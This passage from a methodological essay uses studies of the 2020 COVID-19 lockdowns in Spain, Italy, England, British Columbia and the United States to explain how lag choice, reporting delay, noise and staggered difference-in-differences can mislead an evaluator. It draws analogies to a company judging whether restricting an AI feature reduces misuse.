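In *Chasing the ghost of infection past*, Santamaría and Hortal (2020) looked for trend breaks in the cumulative numbers of cases and deaths in Spain, Madrid and Catalonia. They allowed up to five breaks in each series and chose the number with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that rewards a close fit and penalises each extra parameter. They used data only up to 13 April because Spain then nearly doubled its testing and began counting patients diagnosed from symptoms alone.

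They took the lag from other research. Symptoms appear five or six days after infection, and Spanish patients waited a median of six more days for a test, which gave a lag of 12 days for cases. For deaths they used 17 days. The table shows the breaks they found in national cases, first with their own lag and then with a lag of 5 to 11 days.

| Break in recorded cases | Fall in growth rate | Origin with a 12-day lag | Origin with a lag of 5 to 11 days | Events in the 5-to-11-day period |
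|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–14 March | 42% | 1–2 March | 2–9 March | Official health advice; mass demonstrations and football matches on 7–8 March |
| 19 March | 19% | 7 March | 8–14 March | Regional school closures from 10 March; lockdown announced on 13 March |
| 26–27 March | 44% | 14–15 March | 15–22 March | Lockdown in force from 15 March |
| 1 April | 38% | 20 March | 21–27 March | Lockdown continues |
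| 5 April | 46% | 24 March | 25–31 March | Non-essential businesses close at the end of the month |

Whichever lag is used, the breaks of 13–14 and 19 March originated before the lockdown took effect. The growth rate fell by 53 per cent across the two breaks. Santamaría and Hortal trace the mid-March slowdown to infections about two weeks earlier, although Spanish media saw it as a success for social distancing.

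The break of 26–27 March is the first that the lockdown could have caused. Madrid and Catalonia had breaks on the same dates, and growth in deaths slowed on 3 or 4 April in all three series. Assuming a 17-day lag, that slowdown dates back to 17 or 18 March. This is fairly good evidence that something important changed around the start of the lockdown.

Santamaría and Hortal found no break that they could attribute to the closure of non-essential businesses on 30–31 March, but this is very weak evidence that the closure failed. If the lag was 12 days, the closure would have begun to affect the count on 11 or 12 April, and their data ended on 13 April. If the lag was five or six days, the break of 5 April would fit the closure well.

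### What happened before the lockdown

Santamaría and Hortal attribute the early slowdown mainly to public awareness and official advice on hygiene and distancing. They compared the breaks with Google's phone location data and with an index of how strict government measures were. Movement fell sharply from 11–12 March, one or two days before the government announced the lockdown. People may have been anticipating the announcement, but Madrid and the Basque province of Álava had closed their schools on 10 March, according to *Joint Analysis of the Epidemic Evolution and Human Mobility*, so some families had to move around less.

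Neither movement nor government strictness changed at the time of the earliest breaks. If people became more careful in the first days of March, it must have been in ways that phones don't record, such as washing their hands. Santamaría and Hortal had no data on handwashing, and they cannot separate the effect of government advice from that of decisions people made after watching the news from Italy.

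Changes in recording could also explain some of the early slowdown. Redondo-Bravo, Sierra Moros and colleagues (2020), in *The first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic in Spain*, report that the country confirmed its first local infection on 26 February, after the virus had already spread unnoticed. When doctors start looking for an illness they have been missing, recorded cases grow faster than infections, and their growth slows once the doctors catch up. Around the peak of the epidemic, Spain prioritized severe cases and essential workers for testing, so most people with mild illness were not counted. This would have slowed the growth in recorded cases again. Santamaría and Hortal treated testing as roughly steady until mid-April.

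Some of the breaks may not mark any event. For national cases, the best model had five breaks, the most that Santamaría and Hortal allowed, as one would expect if growth fell gradually. The percentage growth of a cumulative count also keeps falling even when the number of new cases a day stays the same. Straight lines fitted to such a gradual decline need several breaks, even if nothing happened on those dates. When Santamaría and Hortal used a second program that allowed sudden jumps, they again found breaks around 12–15, 19–20 and 25–29 March but not those at the end of the series, so the April breaks are the most doubtful.

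A sudden rise in infections can also make growth appear to slow afterwards. To test whether their method would have detected infections from the mass events of 7–8 March, Santamaría and Hortal added an artificial one-day burst to the Madrid data. The method found a break about 12 days later, as expected, but growth slowed after the break because the burst had raised the count and then stopped. They suspect that Madrid's first real break, on 10 March, followed a similar jump a day or two earlier. Likewise, if a company restricts an AI feature just after a brief wave of misuse, growth in misuse could appear to slow because the wave has ended.

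Not every reconstruction shows a slowdown before the lockdown. Hyafil and Moriña (2020), in *Analysis of the impact of lockdown on the reproduction number*, estimated cases from hospital reports and found that cases rose sharply until the lockdown, grew more slowly after it, and fell once the government had closed non-essential businesses.

If the early slowdown was real, an evaluator who fits one straight trend to all the data before 15 March and extends it will overestimate both the number of cases Spain would have had without a lockdown and the lockdown's effect. The extended trend assumes that growth would have returned to its earlier average. Even so, the slowdown wouldn't show that Spain could have done without a lockdown, because cases were still growing quickly.

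### Deaths that slowed too soon

In *Evaluation of the lockdowns for the SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in Italy and Spain*, Tobías (2020) used an interrupted time series to compare the growth of diagnosed cases in each country before the lockdown, during the first lockdown, and during the stricter one that followed. According to *Quarantine, physical distancing and social isolation measures*, a review of early research, he estimated that cases in Spain grew by 38.5 per cent a day before the lockdown and by 11.9 per cent a day during the first one, then fell by 2.7 per cent a day during the stricter one. In Italy, daily growth slowed from 21.6 to 12.5 per cent, and then cases fell by 2 per cent a day.

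His figures for deaths are a useful check, because deaths respond much later than cases. Spain's first lockdown lasted about two weeks before the government tightened it. Redondo-Bravo and colleagues found a median of 15 days from first symptoms to death, not counting the time from infection to symptoms. Most of the people who died in those two weeks must therefore have caught the virus before the lockdown. Yet the daily growth in deaths fell from 59.3 to 17.6 per cent, a 70 per cent drop and almost the same proportion as for cases.

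The lockdown can't have caused most of that drop. Some of it probably reflects the very small numbers at the start, when a few extra deaths meant a large percentage increase. Some may reflect the slowdown in infections that Santamaría and Hortal dated to late February and early March. Whatever the cause, it would also have affected cases, so the lockdown probably caused less of the drop in case growth than a simple before-and-after comparison suggests.

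Tobías's article appeared too early to measure the effect of the second lockdown. It came out on 6 April, about a week after Spain closed non-essential businesses. With a 12-day lag, the latest cases he could have used came from infections around 25 March, before the closure. The improvement he found during the second lockdown would then be a delayed effect of the first. Santamaría and Hortal found no effect of the same closure, but they did not have enough data to judge it either.

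### Six days, counted by date of illness

Redondo-Bravo and colleagues had individual records for 218,652 confirmed Spanish cases, so they could count them by the date each person fell ill. Where this date was missing, they subtracted six days from the date of diagnosis. Daily cases peaked on 20 March. The researchers date the start of the decline to six days after the lockdown began, and they credit the lockdown with the decline.

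The six-day delay agrees quite well with the 12 days that Santamaría and Hortal used, because it leaves out the time between first symptoms and diagnosis, which was a median of six days. A peak in illness on 20 March therefore corresponds to diagnoses around 26 March, when the growth of reported cases slowed most consistently across Spain.

Fernández-Navarro, Nuñez and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of lockdown on COVID-19 transmissibility during the first pandemic wave*, looked for the same pattern in different parts of Spain. They sorted the regions into two groups by the shape of their epidemics. The epidemic had started six days earlier in the hardest-hit group, but in both groups a steep fall began six days after the lockdown. If outbreaks slowed once they reached a certain age or size, the fall should have begun later in the other group. The shared date suggests a national cause, which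 could include that week's alarming news as well as the lockdown.

Individual regions varied around the two averages. In the less affected group, the peak came between two days before the lockdown and eight days after it. The national reproduction number had been falling since 9–10 March, when it was 2.33, and it dropped below 1 on 24 March. Because Fernández-Navarro and colleagues calculated it from dates of illness, the infections behind the first part of that fall happened even earlier. Their data therefore fit a slowdown that began before the lockdown and continued during it.

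### Seventeen and 19 days in Italy

Bonacini, Gallo and Patriarca (2021), in *Identifying policy challenges of COVID-19 in hardly reliable data*, estimated the lag from the case counts of Italy's 107 provinces rather than taking it from other research. They related each day's new cases to the previous day's total and let that relationship change on up to five dates, or breaks. They tried every combination of dates between 5 March and 24 April, and the model with three breaks had the best AIC. Italy had introduced three national measures, so they matched the breaks with the measures in chronological order.

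| Break | New cases as a share of the previous total, before and after | Measure that the economists matched with it | Events 5 to 11 days before the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March | 12.5%, 6.7% | School closure on 5 March (17 days) | Main lockdown extended to the whole country on 12 March |
| 28 March in the north, 31 March elsewhere | 6.7%, 4.0% | Main lockdown on 9 March in the north and 12 March elsewhere (19 days) | Closure of non-essential businesses announced on 21 March |
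| 5 April | 4.0%, 2.8% | Closure of non-essential businesses on 26 March (10 days) | The same closure takes effect |

The three-day gap in the second row is an assumption the economists built into the model because the northern provinces had locked down three days earlier.

On this reading, closing schools slowed the epidemic more than the main lockdown did. Bonacini and colleagues suggest that the closure kept many parents at home and that its announcement alarmed people into taking precautions the rules didn't require. Google searches for "Coronavirus Italia" rose from 4 March, when the government announced the closure, and electricity use began to fall soon afterwards, before most businesses had to shut.

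The announcement could explain why the effect was so large, but it makes the delay harder to explain. A change in behaviour on 4 March would normally have affected the case count between 9 and 15 March, a week or more before the break.

Bonacini and colleagues link each break to a measure only by the order of the breaks. A different matching would give exactly the same AIC, and a constant lag of ten days also works. It would match the national lockdown of 12 March with the break on 22 March, the announcement of 21 March with the break on 31 March outside the north, and the business closure of 26 March with the break on 5 April. The national lockdown would then have had the largest effect, and no break would be attributed to the school closure. A constant lag would also remove the need to explain why the delay rose from 17 to 19 days and then nearly halved, which Bonacini and colleagues attribute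 to overloaded hospitals and laboratories, followed by faster testing.

Long delays were possible in Italy. According to *The early phase of the COVID-19 outbreak in Lombardy, Italy* (2020), it took about two weeks for the records to include 90 per cent of the cases that began on a given day. Adding five days for incubation gives roughly 19 days from infection until nearly all the reports arrive. But a sudden fall in infections would start to show much sooner, when the fastest reports came in.

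Other studies of Italy assumed different lags and would have interpreted the same slowdown differently. Bonacini and colleagues dated it to 22 March and attributed it to school closures. *Excess Deaths and Hospital Admissions for COVID-19 Due to a Late Implementation* assumed that the lockdown of 9 March would take two weeks to have an effect, so a slowdown around 23 March would count as evidence for the lockdown. *Progression of confirmed COVID-19 cases after the implementation of control measures* had found effects after 8 to 11 days in China and South Korea, and suggested that Italy might have acted too late for its measures to work as well, because it saw no effect there by 23 March. That was only a day after the slowdown began by Bonacini and colleagues' dates.

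### Choosing the lag after seeing the data

With a lag of 5 to 11 days, the periods in the Spanish table cover every date from 2 to 31 March. If Spain had introduced a useless measure on any of those days, an evaluator could have found a slowdown 5 to 11 days later and credited the measure. Italy had only three breaks, but with a lag of 5 to 19 days, their periods cover every date from 3 to 31 March. A match between a measure and a break is therefore weak evidence that the measure worked, because nearly any date in March would have produced one.

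If an evaluator can also choose the lag after seeing the results, almost no result counts against a restriction. Secco and Conte (2022), in *To lockdown or not to lockdown*, had to shift the data by 27 days for Spain and 35 for Italy to line up the lockdowns with falling cases. For Italy, 35 days from 9 March is 13 April, more than a week after the last break that Bonacini and colleagues found. Many other things can reduce an epidemic over five weeks.

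Lopez Bernal and colleagues want the form of the effect, including its lag, fixed in advance, because choosing it from the outcome data makes it easier to mistake chance fluctuations for an effect. They recommend basing the choice on existing knowledge of how the intervention works, or on other data when that knowledge is limited, and then checking whether the result holds with a different lag. The six-day wait between symptoms and diagnosis in Spain is useful for choosing a lag because it comes from patients' records and doesn't depend on whether the lockdown worked. A company could measure a similar delay for AI misuse before introducing a restriction by comparing the dates of past incidents with the dates it received the reports.

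## England and British Columbia, 2020: how long an effect takes to become detectable

The lag also depends on which record an evaluator uses. On 23 March 2020 the British government closed schools and many businesses, banned gatherings of more than two people and told everyone to stay at home. *The impact of social and physical distancing measures on COVID-19 activity* (Lopez Bernal, Sinnathamby and colleagues, 2021) examined 15 English records for the first sign of an effect from these measures. Google searches for symptoms began to fall after 5 days, hospital admissions after 12 and deaths after 17.

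Even after an effect begins to appear in recorded data, it may be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. In *Long time frames to detect the impact of changing COVID-19 measures*, Stockdale, Doig and colleagues (2021) estimated that a change in distancing rules in British Columbia, Canada, took 10 days or more to make a substantial difference to the number of cases, but that the difference took 20 to 26 days to become measurable in reported cases.

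### Fifteen records of one lockdown

Lopez Bernal's team counted an effect as detectable from the date when a record peaked or began to fall, and compared that date with the lag they expected from the course of the illness. They had no comparison group and did not estimate what would have happened without the measures. Under their definition, a measure that only slowed the epidemic would have no detectable effect, because the record would keep rising.

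The table shows ten of the records. Each expected lag is the study's median time from first symptoms to that stage of care, plus five days for incubation.

| Record | Expected lag (days) | Began to fall (days after 23 March) |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-hours doctor consultations for acute respiratory infection | 5 or more | −12 |
| Out-of-hours doctor consultations for difficulty breathing | 5 or more | 2 |
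| Google searches for COVID-19 symptoms | 5 | 5 |
| Daytime doctor consultations recorded as COVID-19 | 10 | 12 |
| Hospital admissions | 9 | 12 |
| Critical care admissions | 14 | 12 |
| Emergency department visits recorded as COVID-19 | 9 | 14 |
| Share of laboratory tests that were positive | 9 or more | 14 |
| Deaths of confirmed patients | 18 | 17 |
| Respiratory outbreaks, mostly in nursing homes | not estimated | about 28 |

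The order of the dates mostly follows the course of the illness, since people search for their symptoms before they go to hospital, and deaths come later. The exact dates are less reliable. Hospital and critical care admissions both began to fall on 4 April, even though patients entered critical care a median of five days later in their illness than they entered hospital.

Two indicators began to fall too early for the lockdown to be the cause. Consultations for difficulty breathing began to fall on 25 March, when very few people infected after the lockdown could have had symptoms. Consultations for acute respiratory infection, a category that covers many illnesses besides COVID-19, peaked on 10 March, 13 days before the lockdown (12 in the study). Lopez Bernal and colleagues suggest that the early changes came from people acting on their own or following earlier government advice. From 12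 March the government asked people with a cough or fever to isolate, and from 16 March it advised everyone to avoid non-essential contact.

Changes in recording also affected some of the data. The health service's telephone line, NHS 111, changed how it classified callers at about the time of the lockdown. It stopped counting callers with COVID-19 symptoms in the usual respiratory categories, so the count dropped at once. The researchers left this series out of their summary, but an evaluator who didn't know about the change could have mistaken the drop for an immediate success. A company that reorganised its abuse-report categories on the day it restricted a product would create the same problem.

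The effect was slow to appear in nursing homes for a different reason. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* that infections among residents kept rising after infections in the wider community had begun to fall. Staff could still bring the virus in, so the lockdown probably did little for residents during part of the four weeks.

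### A lag that fits two explanations

Deaths began to fall almost exactly when the English team expected, but the team had assumed a median of 13 days from symptoms to death, based on only 25 early deaths. *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (Wood, 2021) combined three other studies with means of 17.8 to 20.2 days. Deaths began to fall on 9 April. Counting back from then, infections would have started to fall on 22 March using the shorter interval, or about 15 to 18 March using the longer ones. The fall could therefore reflect the advice of 16 March rather than the lockdown a week later.

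Wood used the full range of intervals and concluded that fatal infections were already falling before the lockdown. He also tested his method on a simulated epidemic that grew until the lockdown and then dropped suddenly. The method put the peak two or three days before the lockdown instead of one day before, so it has a slight bias towards early dates.

Knock and colleagues concluded the opposite, that the lockdown was by far the most effective measure. They estimated that starting it a week earlier could have reduced deaths in the first wave from 48,600 to 25,600. However, their model let the trend in transmission change only on selected policy dates. *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?* (Wood and Wit, 2021) replaced that trend with a smooth curve and found that infections were probably falling some days before the lockdown.

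The antibody survey in *SARS-CoV-2 antibody prevalence in England following the first peak of the pandemic* (Ward, Atchison and colleagues, 2021) points to a later peak. Among 3,493 people with antibodies who gave a date for their symptoms, the number falling ill peaked in the first week of April, which would put the peak in infections after the lockdown began. But they recalled those dates about three months later. The English records show roughly how long an effect takes to appear in each kind of data, but they can't separate the effects of two measures introduced a week apart.

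### When an effect exists and when it can be measured

Stockdale and colleagues used a version of the SIR model in which some people keep their distance from others. A number *f* describes how much contact those people still have, from 1 (normal contact) to 0 (none). The team fitted the model to British Columbia's daily case counts.

First, they asked when distancing would make a substantial difference to the epidemic. They ran 100 pairs of simulations, each with one run with distancing and one without. Each pair used a different value for how fast the virus spreads, because that was uncertain. They counted the difference as substantial on the first day when at least 95 per cent of the pairs had at least 10 fewer active cases with distancing. For a relaxation of the rules, they looked for 10 more cases instead.

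Then they asked how long it would take to estimate *f* from the reported cases. Each day they found the value of *f* that best fitted the data so far, and they accepted the estimate once it had changed by less than 5 per cent over three days.

| Change in distancing | Days until a substantial difference in cases | Days until the estimate settled |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced in March 2020 | 10 (*f* = 0.4) to 17 (*f* = 0.7) | 26 |
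| Relaxed from 0.36 to 0.9 | 14 | 23 (simulated data) |
| Relaxed from 0.36 to 0.65 | 44 | 20 (real data), 23 (simulated data) |
| Relaxed from 0.36 to 0.5 | more than 45 | 30 (simulated data) |

In the third row, the estimate of *f* settled before the difference in cases became substantial. This is possible because a moderate relaxation took a long time to add 10 active cases in nearly every simulation, while *f* could be estimated from smaller changes in the daily counts. With a threshold of five cases, the difference would have counted as substantial sooner.

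Estimating the size of the effect, which took 26 days, is harder than showing that there was one. The 95 per cent interval for *f* had fallen below 0.99 by day 8, so distancing was probably having some effect, and below 0.9 by day 11. Even the settled estimate was not very accurate. It rose from 0.22 on day 26 to 0.36 nine days later, after several larger outbreaks, so the day-26 estimate had exaggerated how far people had reduced their contacts.

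### Why measurement takes longer

Reporting delay accounts for part of the wait. In British Columbia, an average of almost nine days passed between first symptoms and a reported case. In simulations with that delay, the estimate took 31 days to settle, compared with 20 days when the delay was about four days and 14 days when it was about one day.

The rest comes largely from noise. In another set of simulations, the estimate took 26 days with a realistic amount of noise, 21 days with about half the variance, and 13 days with none, with the same reporting delay in each case. Removing all the noise could therefore let a company detect an effect nearly two weeks sooner, but in practice it could remove only some, for instance by merging duplicate reports.

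The noise was large because cases come in clusters and health services record them unevenly. Under the team's assumptions, a daily count that averages 50 would typically vary by about 23 in either direction, compared with 7 if the cases were independent. A fall from 50 to 40 a day would then be statistically significant only with about five weeks of data on each side of the change, rather than the four days that would be enough for independent cases. Reports of AI misuse may be just as clustered, since one gang of fraudsters can produce hundreds in a week.

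A null result before the detection time has passed doesn't show whether a restriction works. Stockdale and colleagues warn that the commonly used wait of 14 days is too short for judging a change in distancing rules. Before it acts, a company can estimate its own detection time by removing the share of incidents it hopes to prevent from past records and counting the days until its method finds the drop. If the incident count is still flat after that many days, that is evidence against an effect of the size the company tested, but a smaller effect is still possible. The wait may be far longer for a rare harm than for a common one.

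### Early indicators

An evaluator who cannot wait that long may turn to an early indicator, a measure that changes before the harm does. Lampos, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *Tracking COVID-19 using online search*, found that searches for symptoms preceded confirmed cases by an average of 16.7 days and deaths by 22.1 days. The lead over cases varied widely, from 6 days in Australia to 31 in Canada, even after the team excluded South Africa as an outlier.

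People also search for symptoms because they have read about them. On 16 March 2020 a German newspaper published an interview with the virologist Hendrik Streeck, who said that COVID-19 could cause a loss of smell and taste, and media in other countries soon repeated it. Sousa-Pinto, Anto and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Impact of Media Coverage on COVID-19–Related Google Trends Data*, found that searches for these symptoms peaked in the week of 22 to 28 March in 15 of the 17 countries they studied, whatever the state of the epidemic there.

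In England, searches for COVID-19 symptoms began to fall on 28 March, five days after the lockdown was announced. The search index included loss of smell, so fading news interest could explain part of the fall. The index was corrected for media coverage, but nobody knows exactly how many searches the news caused. Lampos and colleagues, who developed the method, also found that the British search score was already falling before the lockdown. The five-day response in the English study is therefore weak evidence that infections had fallen.

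Telephone calls and online reports to the health service seem closer to the illness. In *Analysis of temporal trends in potential COVID-19 cases reported through NHS Pathways* (2021), Leclerc, Nightingale and colleagues compared these reports with hospital deaths in England and found a correlation of 0.94 with deaths 16 days later. This very high correlation rests on only 20 days of reports, from 18 March to 6 April, when reports were mostly falling. Two series that fall over a few weeks can correlate closely for unrelated reasons. Leclerc and colleagues say the link still needs to be tested outside a declining epidemic.

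A link can also weaken after an evaluator has demonstrated it. Nouvellet, Bhatia and colleagues (2021), in *Reduction in mobility and COVID-19 transmission*, compared phone data on people's movements with transmission of the virus in 52 countries. The relationship changed in 42 of them, typically as governments relaxed strict controls. In those countries, movement explained a median of 74 per cent of the variation in transmission before the change and 30 per cent afterwards. People were moving around more but probably taking other precautions, so the same amount of movement spread less disease.

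People's behaviour can cause harm, but it also changes in response to harm. Ringa, Iyaniwura and colleagues (2022), in *Social Contacts and Transmission of COVID-19 in British Columbia, Canada*, surveyed people about their close contacts during new restrictions in autumn 2020. Contacts fell at about the time of the first order, and reported cases fell about two weeks later. But past contacts explained only about 19 per cent of the variation in new cases, and past cases explained about 10 per cent of the variation in contacts, perhaps because people became more careful when they heard that cases were rising.

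An early indicator of AI misuse therefore needs a demonstrated link to harm, and the evaluator has to keep checking that link after the restriction starts. If a company closes its voice-cloning feature, the number of voices cloned with it drops to zero that day, even if fraudsters carry on with saved recordings or a rival product. The number of customers who ask their bank about a suspicious call would be a better indicator, if past records show that these enquiries rise and fall with confirmed fraud. Even then, news about the restriction could prompt more people to ask.

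### Measuring the harm sooner

Evaluators can also shorten the wait by looking for the harm directly instead of waiting for people to report it. Wood argues that testing random samples of the population before the lockdown would have made it clearer whether the earlier measures were working. Edelstein, Obi and colleagues (2020), in *SARS-CoV-2 infection in London, England*, ran similar tests on a community group in London and found that 2.2 per cent were positive in early April and 0.2 per cent in early May. They had no measurement from before the lockdown, so their results show a decline but not when it began.

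A company could check a random sample of conversations with its AI system each week, starting well before a restriction takes effect. It would then not have to wait for victims to notice and report misuse, but it would not detect misuse that had moved to another company's product.

Even with better measurement, it is hard to separate the effect of a policy from other changes that happen at the same time. In 2021 a survey tested more than 98,000 people in each round as England lifted a later lockdown in stages. According to *Trends in SARS-CoV-2 infection prevalence during England's roadmap out of lockdown*, the reproduction number rose by 82 per cent after the first easing, when schools reopened, and fell by 61 per cent at the second. The government had timed the second easing for the Easter school holidays, so the closed schools are a more likely explanation for the fall than the looser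 rules.

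## Comparing places that locked down at different times

England eased its 2021 lockdown everywhere on the same dates, so researchers had no region still under the old rules for comparison. In the United States in spring 2020, by contrast, counties and states issued stay-at-home orders on different dates over about three weeks, and 386 counties in five states never had one. Analysts could therefore use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in counties with an order to the change over the same period in counties without one. National news and a national shortage of tests would affect both groups, so the comparison helps separate their effects from those of the orders.

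Most American studies that used this method concluded that the orders had slowed the spread. The size of the effect is much less certain, and in one reanalysis even its direction depended on technical choices, such as whether to allow each state a separate underlying trend.

### Two groups and two dates

Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2021), in *Stay-at-home orders associate with subsequent decreases in COVID-19 cases and fatalities*, grouped 2,647 counties by the date of their order and compared each group with the 386 counties that had none. They measured growth as the logarithm of the past week's new cases minus the logarithm of new cases in the week before. A value of 0 means weekly cases stayed level, and 0.69 means they doubled. The table shows three of the groups.

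| Date of order | Counties with this date | Growth in these counties, on the day and 21 days later | Growth in counties without an order, same dates | Difference between the two changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March | 209 | 2.63, then 0.41 | 1.50, then 0.54 | −1.26 |
| 30 March | 324 | 1.35, then 0.32 | 1.29, then 0.28 | −0.02 |
| 6 April | 104 | 0.58, then −0.17 | 0.54, then 0.40 | −0.61 |

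Growth fell by 2.22 in the counties that acted on 23 March and by 0.96 in the counties without an order. A simple before-and-after study would attribute the whole 2.22 to the order. The difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the fall in the counties without an order, giving −2.22 − (−0.96), or −1.26. Because growth is measured in logarithms, this means the ratio of one week's cases to the previous week's was 72 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been.

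In the 324 counties that acted on 30 March, the largest group in the study, growth fell by 1.03. It fell by 1.01 in the counties without an order, so the estimated effect is almost zero. Without that comparison, the orders would have appeared to work.

The large effect for 23 March is also less convincing than it looks. Those counties started with much faster growth than the comparison group, but three weeks later the two groups had nearly the same growth rate. The gap on the day of the order accounts for 1.13 of the estimated effect of 1.26. If fast outbreaks tend to slow down more than slow ones, this method would find a large effect even if the orders did nothing. The counties that acted on 6 April provide better evidence because both groups started with about the same growth rate. However, the same 386 counties serve as the comparison for every date, so a few local outbreaks there in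 late April would have made all the April orders look effective.

Fowler and colleagues combined the groups in a regression that also controlled for testing. They estimated that orders reduced weekly cases by 30.2 per cent after one week, 40.0 per cent after two and 48.8 per cent after three, and prevented about 390,000 cases (170,000 to 680,000) in those three weeks. The regression measures growth from one week to the next, so these reductions should compound. Taken literally, they would leave weekly cases in the third week 79 per cent below what they would have been without the orders.

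### The effect day by day

An event study estimates the effect separately for each day before and after a restriction. The same team used one in an earlier version of the research, *The Effect of Stay-at-Home Orders on COVID-19 Infections* (2020). Their model is

gᵢₜ = αᵢ + θₜ + Σₖ δₖ·1(date t is k days after the order in county i) + uᵢₜ

Here gᵢₜ is the daily percentage growth of active infections in county i on date t. αᵢ covers anything about the county that stays the same, such as the age of its population, and θₜ covers anything that affects the whole country on that date. Each δₖ is the estimated effect k days after the order, compared with the day before the order. δₖ should be close to zero for days before the order. If it isn't, either people changed their behaviour early or growth rates in the two groups were already diverging.

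The order had reduced daily growth by 3.9 percentage points after one week, 6.9 points after two weeks and 22.6 points after 27 days. Growth in these counties had peaked at 17.2 per cent a day, so a reduction of 22.6 points would make an outbreak shrink.

An effect that grows like this looks small if measurement stops early. The daily estimates average 2.8 points in the first week, 5.0 in the second, 9.3 in the third and 16.1 in the fourth. An evaluator with only one week of data would have reported 2.8 points, about a third of the four-week average of 8.3.

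Both ends of this series are doubtful, however. The estimates were already negative on the day of the order, and by day 2 the reduction was 2.7 points and statistically significant. An order couldn't have had a measurable effect that quickly, because tests often took a week to come back. Fowler and colleagues suggest that other local measures, introduced at nearly the same time, also had an effect, and they note that growth peaked on average three days before the orders. The estimated reductions for days 0 to 4 average about 2 points. If other causes produced that reduction and continued to, they would account for about half of the effect at one week and much less later.

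The data stopped in mid-April, so only counties with an order by about 20 March could have been under one for 27 days. There were about 60 of these counties, nearly all in California. The increase from 3.9 to 22.6 points is therefore partly due to a change in which counties the estimate covers. Alfano and Ercolano's international comparison had the same problem at its longest delays.

### When the comparison group is already restricted

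When places lock down at different times, those that act late can serve as a comparison for those that act early. The usual regression also uses the early places as a comparison for the late ones. Goodman-Bacon and Marcus (2020), in *Using Difference-in-Differences to Identify Causal Effects of COVID-19 Policies*, show why this goes wrong with the example of Madrid, which locked down in mid-March, and Liverpool, which did so about ten days later. Until Liverpool locks down, it can be used to estimate what would have happened in Madrid without a lockdown. After that, the regression uses Madrid to estimate what would have happened in Liverpool, although Madrid's cases are still responding to its own lockdown.

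Suppose a company restricts an AI feature in country A from week 2 and in country B from week 4. Without the restriction, each country would have 100 incidents of misuse a week. The restriction prevents 10 incidents in its first week, 20 in its second, 30 in its third and so on.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 100 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Country B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 80 |

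Comparing A with B in weeks 2 and 3 correctly shows that A's restriction prevented an average of 15 incidents a week. But if the analyst then uses A as the comparison for B's restriction, weekly incidents fall by 15 in B and by 20 in A from weeks 2 and 3 to weeks 4 and 5, so the restriction seems to have added five incidents a week in B. The standard regression combines the two comparisons and finds a reduction of just 1.7 a week, while the true average over all the restricted weeks is 21.7.

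The solution is to compare each newly restricted place only with places that have no restriction yet. In the 2020 version of the county study, 29 per cent of the weight came from comparisons between late adopters and counties already under an order. The published version avoids the problem by using only counties that never had an order as the comparison group.

If every place eventually locks down, a comparison between two places can last only until the later one does, which leaves very little time. The comparison between Madrid and Liverpool ends after nine or ten days. With a response lag of 5 to 11 days, much of the effect would not yet appear in the records.

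Dave, Friedson and colleagues had a similar problem in *Were Urban Cowboys Enough to Control COVID-19?* (2020), which studied Texas, where 85 of the 254 counties issued their own orders before the state did on 2 April. They handled the lag by estimating separate effects for days 0 to 4, 5 to 8, 9 to 18 and beyond 18 after an order began, periods chosen partly to reflect the incubation period. In the counties that acted early, case growth fell by 19 to 26 percentage points after two and a half weeks. But most of these orders began only about ten days before the state's, so by then the rest of Texas had been under an order for about a week.

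### Outbreaks that do not run in parallel

Difference-in-differences assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the restriction the outcome would have changed by the same amount in both groups. Epidemics usually violate this assumption. If cases double every week in two towns, one with 100 cases and the other with 50, a week later they have 200 and 100. The first town gained 50 more cases than the second, so if it had issued an order that week, the estimated effect of the order would be 50 extra cases. Taking logarithms fixes this example, because cases doubled in both towns, but it no longer works once one outbreak slows down before the other.

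The problem was serious in the United States because the states with the worst outbreaks tended to act first. Callaway and Li (2021) report in *Policy Evaluation during a Pandemic* that total cases in the eight states that acted first rose from 115 per million people on 21 March to 4,702 on 25 April. In the ten states without an order, they rose from 52 to 1,918. Subtracting the second increase from the first suggests that the orders caused about 2,700 extra cases per million, which is implausible.

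Callaway and Li then ran the standard regression four ways, using either the number of cases or its logarithm, with or without a separate straight-line trend for each state. Without the trends, the orders appeared to increase cases. With the trends and logarithms, they appeared to reduce cases a great deal. When Callaway and Li switched to newer methods that avoid the problem with staggered adoption, the versions with trends also showed an increase.

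Analysts normally choose between such versions by checking for false effects before the orders began. That check did not help here because none of the four versions of the standard regression showed a large difference beforehand. There were probably so few cases then that even a real difference would have been hard to see. Finding no difference before a restriction is therefore weak evidence of parallel trends when the outcome was still rare.

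A larger dataset doesn't help either. Callaway and Li simulated epidemics in places with 1,000 people each and gave half of the places a policy that had no effect. In one set of simulations, the virus arrived on average on day 40 in the places with the policy and on day 80 in the others, and the policy began on day 150. With 250 places, difference-in-differences found a statistically significant effect 44 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for a sound test. With 1,000 places, it found one 95 per cent of the time.

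Callaway and Li prefer to compare places that had similar numbers of current cases just before the order, a method that worked well in the simulations. When they applied it to the states, they found small effects that were not statistically significant. However, they had to leave out 14 states that lacked a good match, including New York and California, so the result provides little evidence about the places with the worst early outbreaks. When they compared counties, they found no effect of Missouri's order compared with Arkansas. Minnesota's order had prevented about 0.46 cases per 1,000 people by 25 April, compared with Iowa.

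They also tested both methods on an imaginary order in South Dakota, which never issued a real one. Difference-in-differences showed a reduction in cases compared with Iowa, while their own method showed no clear effect. School closures may explain part of the apparent reduction, since South Dakota closed its schools on 16 March and Iowa on 3 April.

AI companies are likely to face the same difficulty. If a company first restricts a feature in the countries where fraud is growing fastest, the remaining countries give a poor estimate of what would have happened without the restriction. It would be better to choose the order at random, or at least to compare countries where misuse was at a similar level and growing at a similar rate.

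### People who stayed at home anyway

Even when two places have similar outbreaks, people in the place without a lockdown order may also stay at home. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) used phone location data on visits to 2.25 million American businesses to measure how much of this behaviour the orders caused. Visits fell by 60 per cent between early March and mid-April, and much of the fall came before most orders began.

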